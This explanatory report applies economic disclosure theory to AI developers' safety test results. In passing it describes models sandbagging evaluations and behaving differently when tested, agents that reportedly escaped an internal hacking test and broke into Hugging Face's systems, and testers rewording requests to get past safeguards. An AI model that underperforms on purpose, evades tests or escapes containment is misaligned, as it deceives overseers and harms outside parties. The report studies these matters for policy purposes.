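# Voluntary disclosure of AI safety test results to regulators

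## What do AI developers know that regulators do not?

Disclosure of AI safety test results is voluntary when a developer tells a regulator what its own tests found without being legally required to, or when the law lets the developer decide how much to tell. In this report, a developer is a company that builds AI models, and a regulator is any public body that receives information about models and can impose duties or penalties, or influence a release. Developers run most of the tests on their models and keep the results. Much of what a regulator knows about a new model comes from its developer.

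According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of researchers, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this information. Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry in legal disputes, including access to the model, internal documents that record design decisions, logs of how the system behaves in use, and computing power. A regulator with full access to a model might still lack the computing power to examine it.

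Even developers cannot always predict what a newly trained model will do, and their tests miss things. They have more evidence about the model than regulators do, but not enough to know how dangerous it is.

### What a safety evaluation produces

A safety evaluation is a test of what harm a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released one called DualChem, which it built with the US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test's 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran them on about 30 models. The models typically got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered.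 The test therefore measures a model's willingness to answer as well as its ability.

An invented case shows how such numbers arise inside a company. Larkfield does not exist, and all its figures are illustrative.

Six weeks before a launch, Larkfield's testers give 200 unpublished questions about making toxic chemicals to a version of the new model that never refuses a request. Larkfield has decided in advance that 60% correct counts as dangerous help. With plain prompts, the model gets 90 right (45%). Two testers then spend a fortnight training it further on chemistry texts, giving it a search tool and letting it make several attempts at each question, which raises its score to 140 (70%). Larkfield next trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and sends it 200 dangerous requests. It complies with 10 (5%). After staff who specialise in getting round safeguards spend three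 days rewording the requests, it complies with 50 (25%).

Larkfield now has four accurate numbers: 45, 70, 5 and 25. In a public statement, it could report only the 45 and the 5 without saying anything false.

### Before and after safeguards

The first pair of Larkfield's numbers describes a version of the model with no safety measures, which refuses nothing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls this the pre-mitigation model. Developers often have to build it specially, because they may train for usefulness and refusal at the same time. The second pair describes the post-mitigation model, which has safety training or filters and is normally the one customers use.

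A regulator needs the model's test scores from both before and after safeguards are added. The score after safeguards estimates the harm that someone could do through ordinary use of the model. The score before safeguards approximates the harm if the safeguards fail, which can happen when users find wordings that get past them (jailbreaks), customers retrain the model through a service that the developer sells, or thieves copy the model. Bowen and colleagues explain what each combination of scores implies for release.

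| | Refuses dangerous requests | Complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found before safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even as a download | Possibly safe for now, but safeguards need work before a more capable successor arrives |
| **Dangerous ability found before safeguards** | Possibly safe behind a controlled service; unsafe as a download, and theft becomes a serious risk | Stronger safeguards needed before any release |

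Larkfield's model sits in the bottom row. Which column it belongs in depends on whether one looks at the 5% or the 25%.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured the ability of four models from 2024 and how often they complied with dangerous requests. As outside researchers, they had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured ability indirectly, with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on these questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The models are old and the researchers say their risk thresholds were arbitrary, so the figures are not a reliable safety ranking. They do show that two models with similar knowledge can behave very differently.

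### What stays out of the regulator's sight

A developer knows which safety tests it ran, but a regulator may know only about the ones it reported. If a developer ran twelve evaluations and reported nine, a regulator could check all nine reports, find every figure correct, and still not know that three were missing. For this reason, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) proposed that developers give the government a full account of the evaluations they had run, including the size of the effort and who took part.

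Test results depend partly on how much effort the testers make. Larkfield's score rose from 45% to 70% after two people worked on it for a fortnight, though the model barely changed. Testers call this work elicitation, and nobody can be sure when they have done enough of it. The model can also distort the result. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models in experiments have underperformed during evaluations, a pattern known as sandbagging. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their behaviour, which weakens tests that look only at outputs. A regulator cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak, the testers made too little effort, or the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

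Developers also know about models they have not released. After a public launch, users complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and regulators cannot reliably establish on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to change code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that address this gap, such as how long internal models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what fraction of the company's computing goes to these models. A developer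 could answer these questions from its own records, but an outsider would have very little to go on.

Finally, developers know details of incidents that regulators may not. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the break-in came from its own agents, which were built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed what outsiders still could not tell that month: how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, whether their safeguards differed from those on public models, how quickly OpenAI noticed, and whether similar incidents had happened before. The answers determine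 whether the event looks like a case of weak containment or something much worse. OpenAI volunteered its summary of the incident, which Arnold and Llerena thought existing state laws arguably did not require.

### Hidden facts, hidden effort

These gaps come in two kinds, and economists have a name for each. Adverse selection is the problem that arises when one side cannot see a fact about what the other side is offering. In the textbook example, used-car sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the idea to people choosing among AI systems of unknown quality.

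In a hypothetical market, customers would pay 100 for a safe model and 40 for an unsafe one, and half the models on sale are safe. Customers cannot tell which are safe, so they pay the average, 70. If a safe model costs 80 to supply, its developer loses 10 on each sale and eventually leaves the market. Only unsafe models remain, and the price falls to 40.

Regulators face a similar problem when they cannot tell which models need more checks. Suppose ten models are due for release, of which eight need one more week of checks and two need 26. If the regulator delays all ten by the average, six weeks, eight developers wait five weeks longer than they should and two dangerous models are released 20 weeks too early.

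Moral hazard arises when one side cannot observe how much care the other takes, and the careless side does not bear all the harm its carelessness causes. Larkfield's two weeks of elicitation cost money and turned a reassuring result into an awkward one. If the testers had stopped at 45%, the regulator would have received a truthful report of a reassuring score. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers normally design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, rather than to find as many failures as possible. This is a plausible inference from commercial incentives, but it does not measure how often this happens. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to raise a similar worry, that firms may have reasons to conceal or distort information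 about risk and also to prevent anyone from producing it.

A reporting rule can only make a developer disclose facts it already has. To get the results of tests that nobody has run, the regulator needs a minimum standard of testing or someone on site at the developer.

### What a report can prove

A disclosure is verifiable if the receiver can check it, so that the sender can withhold it but cannot falsify it. If Larkfield hands over its questions, the model's raw answers and access to the exact version it tested, the regulator can rerun twenty randomly chosen questions to see whether they support the 70% result. The regulator cannot do this if Larkfield writes only that it found no meaningful increase in risk. Bowen and colleagues found a similar problem in Meta's account of its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. The account was one sentence long, and readers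 could not tell whether Meta had tested the model before or after adding safeguards.

A developer can usually back up a report that its model is dangerous more easily than a report that it is safe. A single transcript with a correct recipe for something dangerous proves that the model can produce it, but failed attempts, however many, don't prove that it can't, because a more determined tester might have succeeded. A developer that reports safety is therefore partly asking the regulator to believe that it tried hard to find the danger.

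### Who hears it, and under what duty

Regulators, auditors and the public can do different things with the same safety test result. A regulator can act on it, which is both the reason to disclose it and the developer's main reason to hesitate. An auditor, an independent body that checks a developer's safety claims, can examine confidential evidence but usually cannot order the developer to do anything. The public can stop buying the developer's products but can do little checking of its own, and it includes competitors and would-be poisoners.

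*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included Google DeepMind researchers, proposes sorting information by audience. Only government would receive details of how a developer trains its models. Findings about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest summaries for the public and details for regulators and trusted third parties. In Larkfield's case, the public might learn that the model crossed a chemistry threshold and that the company added safeguards. An auditor would get the version of the model that refuses nothing, and the regulator would get all four numbers and the test logs.

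An auditor's freedom to publish depends on the terms of its access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Frontier Risk Report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also cautions that more detailed public reports may make developers less willing to take part.

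Disclosure can be voluntary to different degrees. In some cases developers have no duty to disclose. In October 2026 three US agencies asked developers to share incidents and near-misses in which AI agents override their operators' controls, but developers may decline, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In other cases developers must disclose but largely decide what to include. In Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading of California's SB 53, developers must file confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and the law doesn't define terms that trigger the duty, such as "extensively". They also found no mechanism in the law for independent verification, which leaves a developer that doesn't expect to be checked with considerable choice about what to report.

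The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally voluntary, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains.

### What regulators would do with the results

Kolt and colleagues give three reasons for wanting reports: to make people aware of large-scale risks, to push developers towards better safety practices, and to give policymakers enough information to write sensible rules. They also describe what could follow a report. If Larkfield disclosed its 70% result, the regulator could bring in government chemists, ask how the safeguards work, commission further tests, and revise the thresholds at which its rules apply. Other developers could look for the same ability in their own models. None of these steps requires punishing Larkfield,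 but Larkfield cannot be sure it will avoid punishment when it decides whether to report.

Much of the value of disclosure comes from its timing. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports at least a month before training began and again a month before release, so that officials could prepare for a launch instead of reacting to it. They imagined a team of one policy manager and two technical experts passing recommendations to standards bodies, regulators and national security advisers. Their proposal was a pilot design based on interviews, so it gives reasons to expect a benefit but does not measure one.

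Mulani and Whittlestone thought that giving regulators access to a model could not replace reports from its developer, because developers run some evaluations that government lacks the expertise to run, using a model does not reveal everything about it, and reports can arrive before training is finished. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a government needs experts to write questions that no model has seen. Checking a developer's claims about how training shaped a model is even harder. Repeating the training to see whether it produces the same result is too expensive, since the *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

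However, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told AP that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. This bears on another of Kolt and colleagues' conditions, that whoever receives developers' reports should be independent enough to act on them impartially. On its current budget, CAISSI can examine some models closely, but for most of what happens inside the companies it has to rely on what they choose to send.

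## Why would a developer reveal a bad test result without being forced to?

A developer may reveal a bad result because silence would lead the regulator to suspect a worse one. Developers with middling results therefore disclose them, which makes those who stay silent look worse, until nearly every developer with a result has come forward. Economists call this process "unraveling". If it always happened, even a regulator as short of money as CAISSI would learn most of what it needs without compelling anyone to report.

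### How silence unravels

In a simple example, a developer's safety score is equally likely to be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and higher scores mean safer models. The developer wants the regulator to think its model is as safe as possible. It can show its score or stay silent, but it cannot fake it. The regulator starts by assuming that a silent developer is average.

| Regulator's estimate of a silent developer | Scores at which disclosing now pays | Scores still hidden |
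|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60, 80, 100 | 0, 20, 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 0, 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | None | 0 |

A developer with a score of 40 would stay silent if the regulator then estimated its score at 50, the average. Once the better developers have disclosed, though, the regulator would estimate a silent developer's score at only 20, so the developer reveals its 40. The developer with 0 gains nothing by disclosing, but by then the regulator can work out its score. The rounds only illustrate the logic. If everyone understands it, they can go straight to the outcome in the last row.

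*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) made this argument about a seller who knows the quality of a product that buyers cannot yet judge. Its example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller can leave the number off the label but cannot print a false one. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three". For the same reason, a buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six, the worst number the claim allows. If Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, announced that its model scored "under 60%" on dangerous chemistry questions, a reader who followed Grossman would assume a score just under 60%.

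Suppose two developers with different scores tell the regulator the same thing. The regulator has to give both the same estimate, which lies between the two scores. The developer with the better score could then get a better estimate by revealing its exact score, so it would not have stayed with the shared message.

In Grossman's argument, the seller has no competitors and never expects to meet the buyers again, and the buyers need no experience of the seller. Grossman chose these conditions because they give a seller the strongest reasons to hide something. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) presents a game-theoretic version of the argument, in which a buyer can infer that any information a salesman leaves out is unfavorable to the product.

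In Grossman's model, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose anyway. The case for requiring developers to disclose AI test results therefore depends partly on how much real developers and regulators differ from the model.

### What the argument takes for granted

Complete unraveling needs all of the following:

- Disclosure costs the developer nothing, and the regulator can check what it receives.
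- The regulator knows that the developer has a result.
- The regulator treats silence sceptically, and its low opinion costs the developer something.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good.

In Grossman's market, a seller who stays silent gets a lower price because buyers become suspicious. But if a regulator cannot delay a release, order more tests or penalize silence, a developer that stays silent may not care what the regulator thinks of it.

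### When the developer may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon extended Dye's model in 1988. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, had already analyzed a similar case, in which a firm's product test sometimes gives no usable result.

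In an illustrative example, 500 of 1,000 developers have a safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The other 500 have no result, and their models are of average safety, at 0.5. Any of the 1,000 can say they have no result to report, and the regulator cannot tell who is telling the truth.

The regulator begins by assuming that a silent developer would score 0.5, so the 250 developers with better scores disclose. The silent group now consists of 500 developers with no result and 250 hiding scores that average 0.25, which brings the group's average down to about 0.417. Developers with scores between 0.417 and 0.5 then disclose as well, and the average settles at about 0.414. A developer with a score of 0.3 does better by staying silent, because the 500 developers with nothing to report raise the silent group's average.

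The general rule comes from setting the cutoff equal to the average of the silent group. If *p* is the chance that a developer has no result, and developers hide every score below *t*, then

*t* = [*p* × ½ + (1 − *p*) × *t* × *t*/2] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *t*]

The top line is the total quality of the two silent groups, and the bottom line is their combined size. The solution is *t* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*).

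| Chance that a developer has a result | Developers hide scores below | Silent with no result (of 1,000) | Silent and hiding a result (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.414 | 500 | 207 |
| 90% | 0.240 | 100 | 216 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 10 | 90 |

When *p* is zero, the cutoff is zero and unraveling is complete, but even a little doubt prevents this. In the last row, 90 developers can hide their results because ten others really have nothing to report. Those 90 have the worst scores, which the regulator most needs to see. Moving from the first row to the second does not reduce the number of developers who hide something, because a smaller share of results stays hidden but more developers have results to hide.

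It is also fairly safe for a firm to pretend it has no test result. Golding notes that buyers usually catch a firm that exaggerates its product's quality, but a firm can always say it never ran the test.

Golding also found that firms disclose more when buyers dislike uncertainty, because buyers then mark down products of unknown quality. If the regulator in the first row subtracts 0.1 from its estimate of every silent developer, the cutoff falls from 0.414 to about 0.318, so more developers disclose. This hurts the 500 developers with no result, because the regulator now rates their models at about 0.318 when they average 0.5.

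### When disclosure costs something

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) calls this kind of work "discretionary-based disclosure", the study of what managers choose to reveal.

Suppose each of the six developers considers disclosing to be as bad as losing 15 points of the regulator's good opinion. The regulator initially rates silent developers at 50, so the developers with 80 and 100 disclose, which leaves them with 65 and 85 after the 15-point loss. The average of the silent group falls to 30, so the developer with 60 discloses. The average then falls to 20, and the developer with 40 discloses because it would be left with 25. The two remaining developers average 10, and the one with 20 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 5. If the loss were 25 points, the developer with 40 would also stay silent.

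Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure costs *c*, and developers who score below a cutoff *t* stay silent. The silent developers' scores then average *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, and *t* = 2*c*. Developers withhold the bottom fifth of results when the cost is 0.1 and the bottom half when it is 0.25. At 0.5 or more, nobody gains by disclosing.

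This kind of silence is easy to interpret, unlike silence in Dye's model. If every developer has a result and the regulator knows the cost, the regulator knows that every silent developer's result is below 2*c*. It can't tell which results are just under that threshold and which are zero, but it knows which developers to inspect.

Part of the cost of disclosure is paying to be believed. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, treat the cost of disclosure as what a firm spends on having an independent third party verify its safety, for instance by testing a sample of products. In their model, a firm with an unsafe product never pays it. An AI developer might also have to give up engineers' time and risk a leak of trade secrets. These burdens may well be greater for bad news, because the transcript that best proves a model's danger may contain working instructions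 for causing harm, so the developer cannot simply post it on a website.

### Are readers sceptical enough?

Everything so far assumes that the regulator draws the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that only half of its officials do, while the other half always assume that a silent developer is average. If the agency's opinion is midway between the trusting officials' 50 and the sceptics' 10, it rates a silent developer at 30. Of the six developers, those scoring 40 or more still disclose, but the one with 20 keeps quiet. Daughety and Reinganum likewise find that firms have less reason to disclose when a small fraction of customers persistently assume that a product is safe.

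Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested people's scepticism in a laboratory. One player, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, the receiver. The researchers also asked players what they expected each other to do. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, so senders who hid bad news were apparently responding sensibly.

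*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports that in disclosure games of this kind, players move towards full disclosure when they repeatedly get feedback that reveals the truth. An AI regulator gets much less practice. It sees a handful of major releases a year and may never learn the scores that developers withhold.

The 2018 experiment removed the option of silence to see what senders would do instead. In each round, the researchers paired players at random and made one the sender and the other the receiver. The sender saw a whole number between 1 and 10 and had to report it truthfully, either by giving the number itself (a simple report) or by giving a string of up to 20 computer-generated numbers that added up to it (a complex report). Receivers wanted to guess the number accurately, and senders wanted them to guess high. In the main sessions, both players learned the true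 number, the sender's choice and the receiver's guess after every round.

Most reports contained more than five numbers, even in the second half of the session. Over time, senders learned to show numbers of 8 or above plainly and to hide numbers of 3 or below in strings of at least 15 numbers. For numbers in between, they used these long strings about a third of the time. The tactic worked, since receivers guessed too high when the true number was low or middling and continued to do so in later rounds.

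Receivers' answers about their beliefs suggest that they saw complexity as a sign of bad news. The researchers' explanation in 2018 was that receivers overestimated their ability to add up the numbers, so they trusted their sums too much. The later journal version of *Complex Disclosure* is more cautious and says that either overconfidence or naivety about senders could explain the mistakes.

The players were adding up numbers in a game, so the size of their errors is weak evidence of how often officials would misjudge a safety report. But the experiment does show a problem that a duty to disclose would not solve, because a developer can comply and still make the worst result hard to find. A regulator could prevent this by asking for results in a fixed format. Distrusting long reports would be cruder and sometimes wrong. In the model of company reporting in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*,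 managers issue complex reports when they have very good news as well as very bad news, because complexity can also convey more precise information.

### Does the argument work for AI?

Safety results are harder to compare than apples, because apples are easy to count and everyone agrees that more is better. Larkfield had four accurate numbers for one model, and a rival's 45% might come from different questions or a weaker attempt to draw out the model's abilities. If the regulator cannot rank two developers' results, the safer developer has little to gain by publishing.

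Grossman recognized that some claims are too vague to verify. A doctor can prove where he trained, but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim the seller will not guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A regulator could treat a statement that a model poses "no meaningful increase in risk" the same way.

The unraveling still depends on the safest developers disclosing first. In the example, the developer with 100 does so because it can prove its score, but an AI developer can seldom prove that its model is safe. If the developers above 50 cannot prove that they are above 50, they cannot distinguish themselves from those who stay silent, and the developers below them feel no pressure to disclose.

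Where buyers cannot check quality, Grossman proposes warranties instead. A carmaker may be unable to prove that its car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will suspect a carmaker that offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for harm that its model causes. In Grossman's model, however, sellers of good and bad products all offer the same full warranty. Buyers stop worrying about quality because they will get their money back, but neither they nor a regulator can learn the quality from the warranty. The basic version of the model also assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas some users of AI models work hard to get round the safeguards.

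Dye's problem, that the regulator may not know a result exists, is probably much worse for some kinds of test than for others. A regulator can be nearly certain that a leading developer has tested whether its new model can help with chemical weapons, because such tests are well known. It has much less reason to suspect an unusual experiment on an internal model. Requiring every developer to run a particular test would remove the doubt about whether that result exists, although such rules can also change which other tests developers choose to run.

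Incidents are harder still, because most of the time there are none, so regulators expect silence. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this pattern. Until Hugging Face disclosed it, the public had no particular reason to read anything into OpenAI's silence. We can't tell from one case why OpenAI then came forward, but Hugging Face's announcement had made it much harder for whoever was responsible to seem to have nothing to report.

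A developer that reports one test result may be withholding others. If it runs three tests whose scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reports only the best, the reported score will average 0.75. A regulator that thinks there was only one test will mistake this for the developer's average score, which is 0.5. To correct for this, the regulator needs to know how many tests the developer ran, not just whether it ran any.

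The assumption that everyone agrees on what a good result is may be the one that fits AI worst. Grossman assumes that all buyers have the same tastes. But a high score on a test of hacking ability will appeal to a company that wants help finding flaws in its own software, and worry a regulator. Some developers will want their model to seem highly capable, and others will want it to seem harmless.

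Suppose there are equal numbers of each kind of developer. Their models' scores for hacking ability are again equally likely to be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, but a high score now means a more dangerous model. Every developer has a result, and disclosure is free and verifiable. Readers are fully sceptical but don't know which kind of developer they are dealing with.

| | Discloses | Hides |
|---|---|---|
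| Developer that wants to look capable | 60, 80, 100 | 0, 20, 40 |
| Developer that wants to look harmless | 0, 20, 40 | 60, 80, 100 |

The hidden scores average 50, the same as readers' initial estimate for a silent developer. No developer can do better by changing its decision, so the process stops after one round with half of all results still hidden. The hidden results include every dangerous result from a developer worried about regulation.

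A regulator can sometimes guess a developer's motives from what it sells. It could also have developers send it their hacking scores in confidence. Customers would not see the scores, so every developer would have the same reason to want a low one, and the regulator could again treat silence as a sign of danger. Kolt and colleagues propose sorting safety information by audience to keep sensitive details out of public view, and making silence informative is another reason to do so.

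Even so, the developer with the most dangerous model would have no reason to disclose its result. The regulator might correctly infer from the developer's silence that the score was 100, but would lack the transcripts and test logs it needs to work out what the model can do and how to stop it.

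## Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A duty to disclose can discourage testing. If the law requires developers to disclose every test result, a developer that fears a bad result can choose not to run the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) explain in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that such a duty makes firms reveal more of what they know about their products' risks, but can lead fewer firms to investigate those risks.

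### An example with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 developers each have a new model. A safe model is worth 100 and an unsafe one nothing, and each kind is equally likely. Developers don't know which kind they have unless they run a test. The test is always right, and its cost is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across developers. A developer can prove its result to outsiders, who otherwise cannot see whether it ran the test.

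If disclosure is voluntary, a developer that finds its model safe discloses the result and gets 100. A developer that stays silent gets *s*, the value outsiders put on a silent developer's model, whether it found its model unsafe or never tested. Testing therefore benefits a developer only if the model turns out to be safe, which happens half the time, so a developer will spend up to (100 − *s*)/2 on testing.

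Outsiders set *s* at the average value of the silent developers' models. If *G* is the share of developers that test, the silent group contains the 1 − *G* that did not test, whose models are worth 50 on average, and the *G*/2 that tested and found a danger, whose models are worth nothing:

*s* = 50 × (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G*/2)

Because costs are spread evenly up to 100, *G* also equals (100 − *s*)/200. Solving the two equations gives *G* = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, and *s* of about 41. Only developers whose test costs less than about 29 run it.

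Suppose the law requires developers to disclose any result they have, and they obey. Outsiders then know that a silent developer has not tested, so they value its model at 50. If the developer tests, they will value the model at 100 half the time and 0 half the time, which also averages 50. Testing costs money and brings no expected gain, so no developer does it.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Duty to disclose any result |
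|---|---|---|
| Value of a silent developer's model | 41 | 50 |
| Developers that test | 293 | 0 |
| Good results published | 146 | 0 |
| Bad results published | 0 | 0 |
| Bad results that only the developer knows | 146 | 0 |

The regulator gets no bad results under either rule. Under voluntary disclosure, though, 146 developers at least know that they have a dangerous model.

### What if the developer can fix the model?

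In the example, the only use for a test result is to show it to outsiders. Real developers also use results to improve their models, which changes the comparison a good deal.

Suppose a developer that has found a danger can remove it for 20 and prove that it has done so. Fixing the model leaves the developer with 80, which is better than hiding the result, so no developer hides it. A test is now worth 40 under either rule, so the duty to disclose doesn't discourage anyone from testing. Under both rules, 400 developers run the test, and 200 of them find a danger and fix it.

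If the repair costs 70, fixing the model leaves only 30, so a developer that may stay silent hides the result and gets 41 instead. Under voluntary disclosure, 293 developers test, and none of the 146 that find a danger fix it. Under the duty, a test is worth 15, so only 150 developers test, but all 75 that find a danger fix it. The duty roughly halves testing but leads to more repairs. In this example, the duty never reduces the number of repairs, whatever they cost, because it discourages only tests that developers would have run just to impress outsiders.

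The example also assumes that developers have no idea how their models will perform. A developer that is privately 80% sure its model is safe expects 80 from a test and at most 50 from silence, so it may well test even under a duty to disclose. Once confident developers test, outsiders become more suspicious of those that don't. The example also ignores harm to anyone other than customers, and reasons to test that are unrelated to outsiders' opinions, such as finding out whether the product works.

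### The general result

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each firm makes a different product and does not know how much harm the product will do. Firms can pay to find out, and the cost varies from firm to firm. Customers will pay less for a product they expect to be more harmful. They know how harmful such products are on average, but cannot see whether a particular firm has tested.

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm reveals its test result only if its product is less harmful than customers would assume if it stayed silent. As in Dye's model, unraveling stops early because customers can't tell firms with bad results from firms with no results. This makes testing more attractive than it is under a duty to disclose. A firm that tests can withhold a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test suffers because customers suspect it of withholding one.

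In this model, firms still have a reason to test under a duty to disclose. A firm that knows how harmful its product is can set its price accordingly, so the knowledge has some value even if the firm has to share it. But the firm gets only part of the benefit, since customers also gain from buying with better information. When demand falls linearly with price, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Firms therefore test too little under the duty, and the freedom to hide bad results acts as a crude subsidy for testing.

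Polinsky and Shavell use a made-up example to show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Nine in ten customers value a product at 5, and the rest value it at 7. The product costs nothing to make and causes harm of either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half of firms and 1 for the other half.

If there is an 80% chance that harm is at the lower level, firms with cheap tests run them under both rules. The duty then only gives customers more information, which raises society's gain per customer from 0.70 to 0.79. If the chance is only 25%, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm under the duty, so no firm pays 0.2 for one. Under voluntary disclosure a test is worth about 0.218, so half the firms test, and society gains about 0.163 per customer, compared with 0.150 under the duty.

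In the second case, the whole advantage of voluntary disclosure comes from good news. Most customers would avoid a product with an expected harm of 5.5, and firms that discover a harm of 4 can win them back by disclosing it. An AI regulator mainly wants the bad news, which stays hidden under voluntary disclosure. The result is therefore a weaker argument against AI reporting duties than it may seem.

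### Earlier versions of the argument

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found, paradoxically, that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary but may not if it is mandatory. According to a working-paper version of Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 article, testing is free in that model. Buyers therefore expect a seller to have tested, and a seller who is allowed to stay silent gains nothing by it. A duty to disclose gives the seller a reason not to test, because buyers can no longer take silence as a sign of a hidden result.

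In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) assumed that testing is costly and concluded that sellers should have to disclose. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers spend too much on information, some of which is foreknowledge that doesn't make anything more valuable. The 293 developers in the example overspend in this way when they cannot fix their models, spending about 4,300 in total on tests that only change who gets a better price. Golding similarly found that firms free to hide results never test too little and may test too much.

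Shavell's conclusion differs from the later one because sellers in his model capture the whole benefit of a sale, so they have the right incentive to test even when they have to disclose. An AI developer probably doesn't capture all of it, because many of the people a safety test protects are not the developer's customers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* drops another of Shavell's assumptions, that the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating. Without that assumption, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure does better.

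### Does liability change the answer?

Everything so far assumes that firms don't pay for the harm they cause. Polinsky and Shavell also consider two liability rules.

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. If courts set the standard correctly, every firm meets it to avoid paying, so customers still bear the harm. The results are therefore the same as with no liability, and either disclosure rule can be better.

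Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation and stop caring about risk, so a duty to disclose makes no difference. The firm still wants to know the risk so it can set a price that covers future claims. If customers can make the product safer by using it carefully, and the law expects them to, the firm even has a reason to volunteer bad news, because customers who know what to avoid will take the right precautions.

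For AI, the equivalence does not hold if a disaster would bankrupt the developer, because the developer would then bear only part of the loss. The economic model also deals with customers who choose to buy a product, while an AI system that helps someone make a weapon may harm people who have never used it.

### Evidence from drug trials

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, studied a 2017 rule of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that required companies to disclose clinical trial results. Companies disclosed more results, and sooner, but took longer to complete trials and to move between early phases. A duty to disclose can therefore affect research before there is anything to disclose. The researchers suggest that a company may slow down because it expects to learn from its rivals' disclosures, so the delays are not direct evidence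 that companies chose to remain ignorant.

Drug companies also cannot skip trials altogether, because the FDA bases its approvals on the results. A duty to disclose is more likely to discourage testing where a developer can release a model without testing it.

### Requiring tests, and requiring good ones

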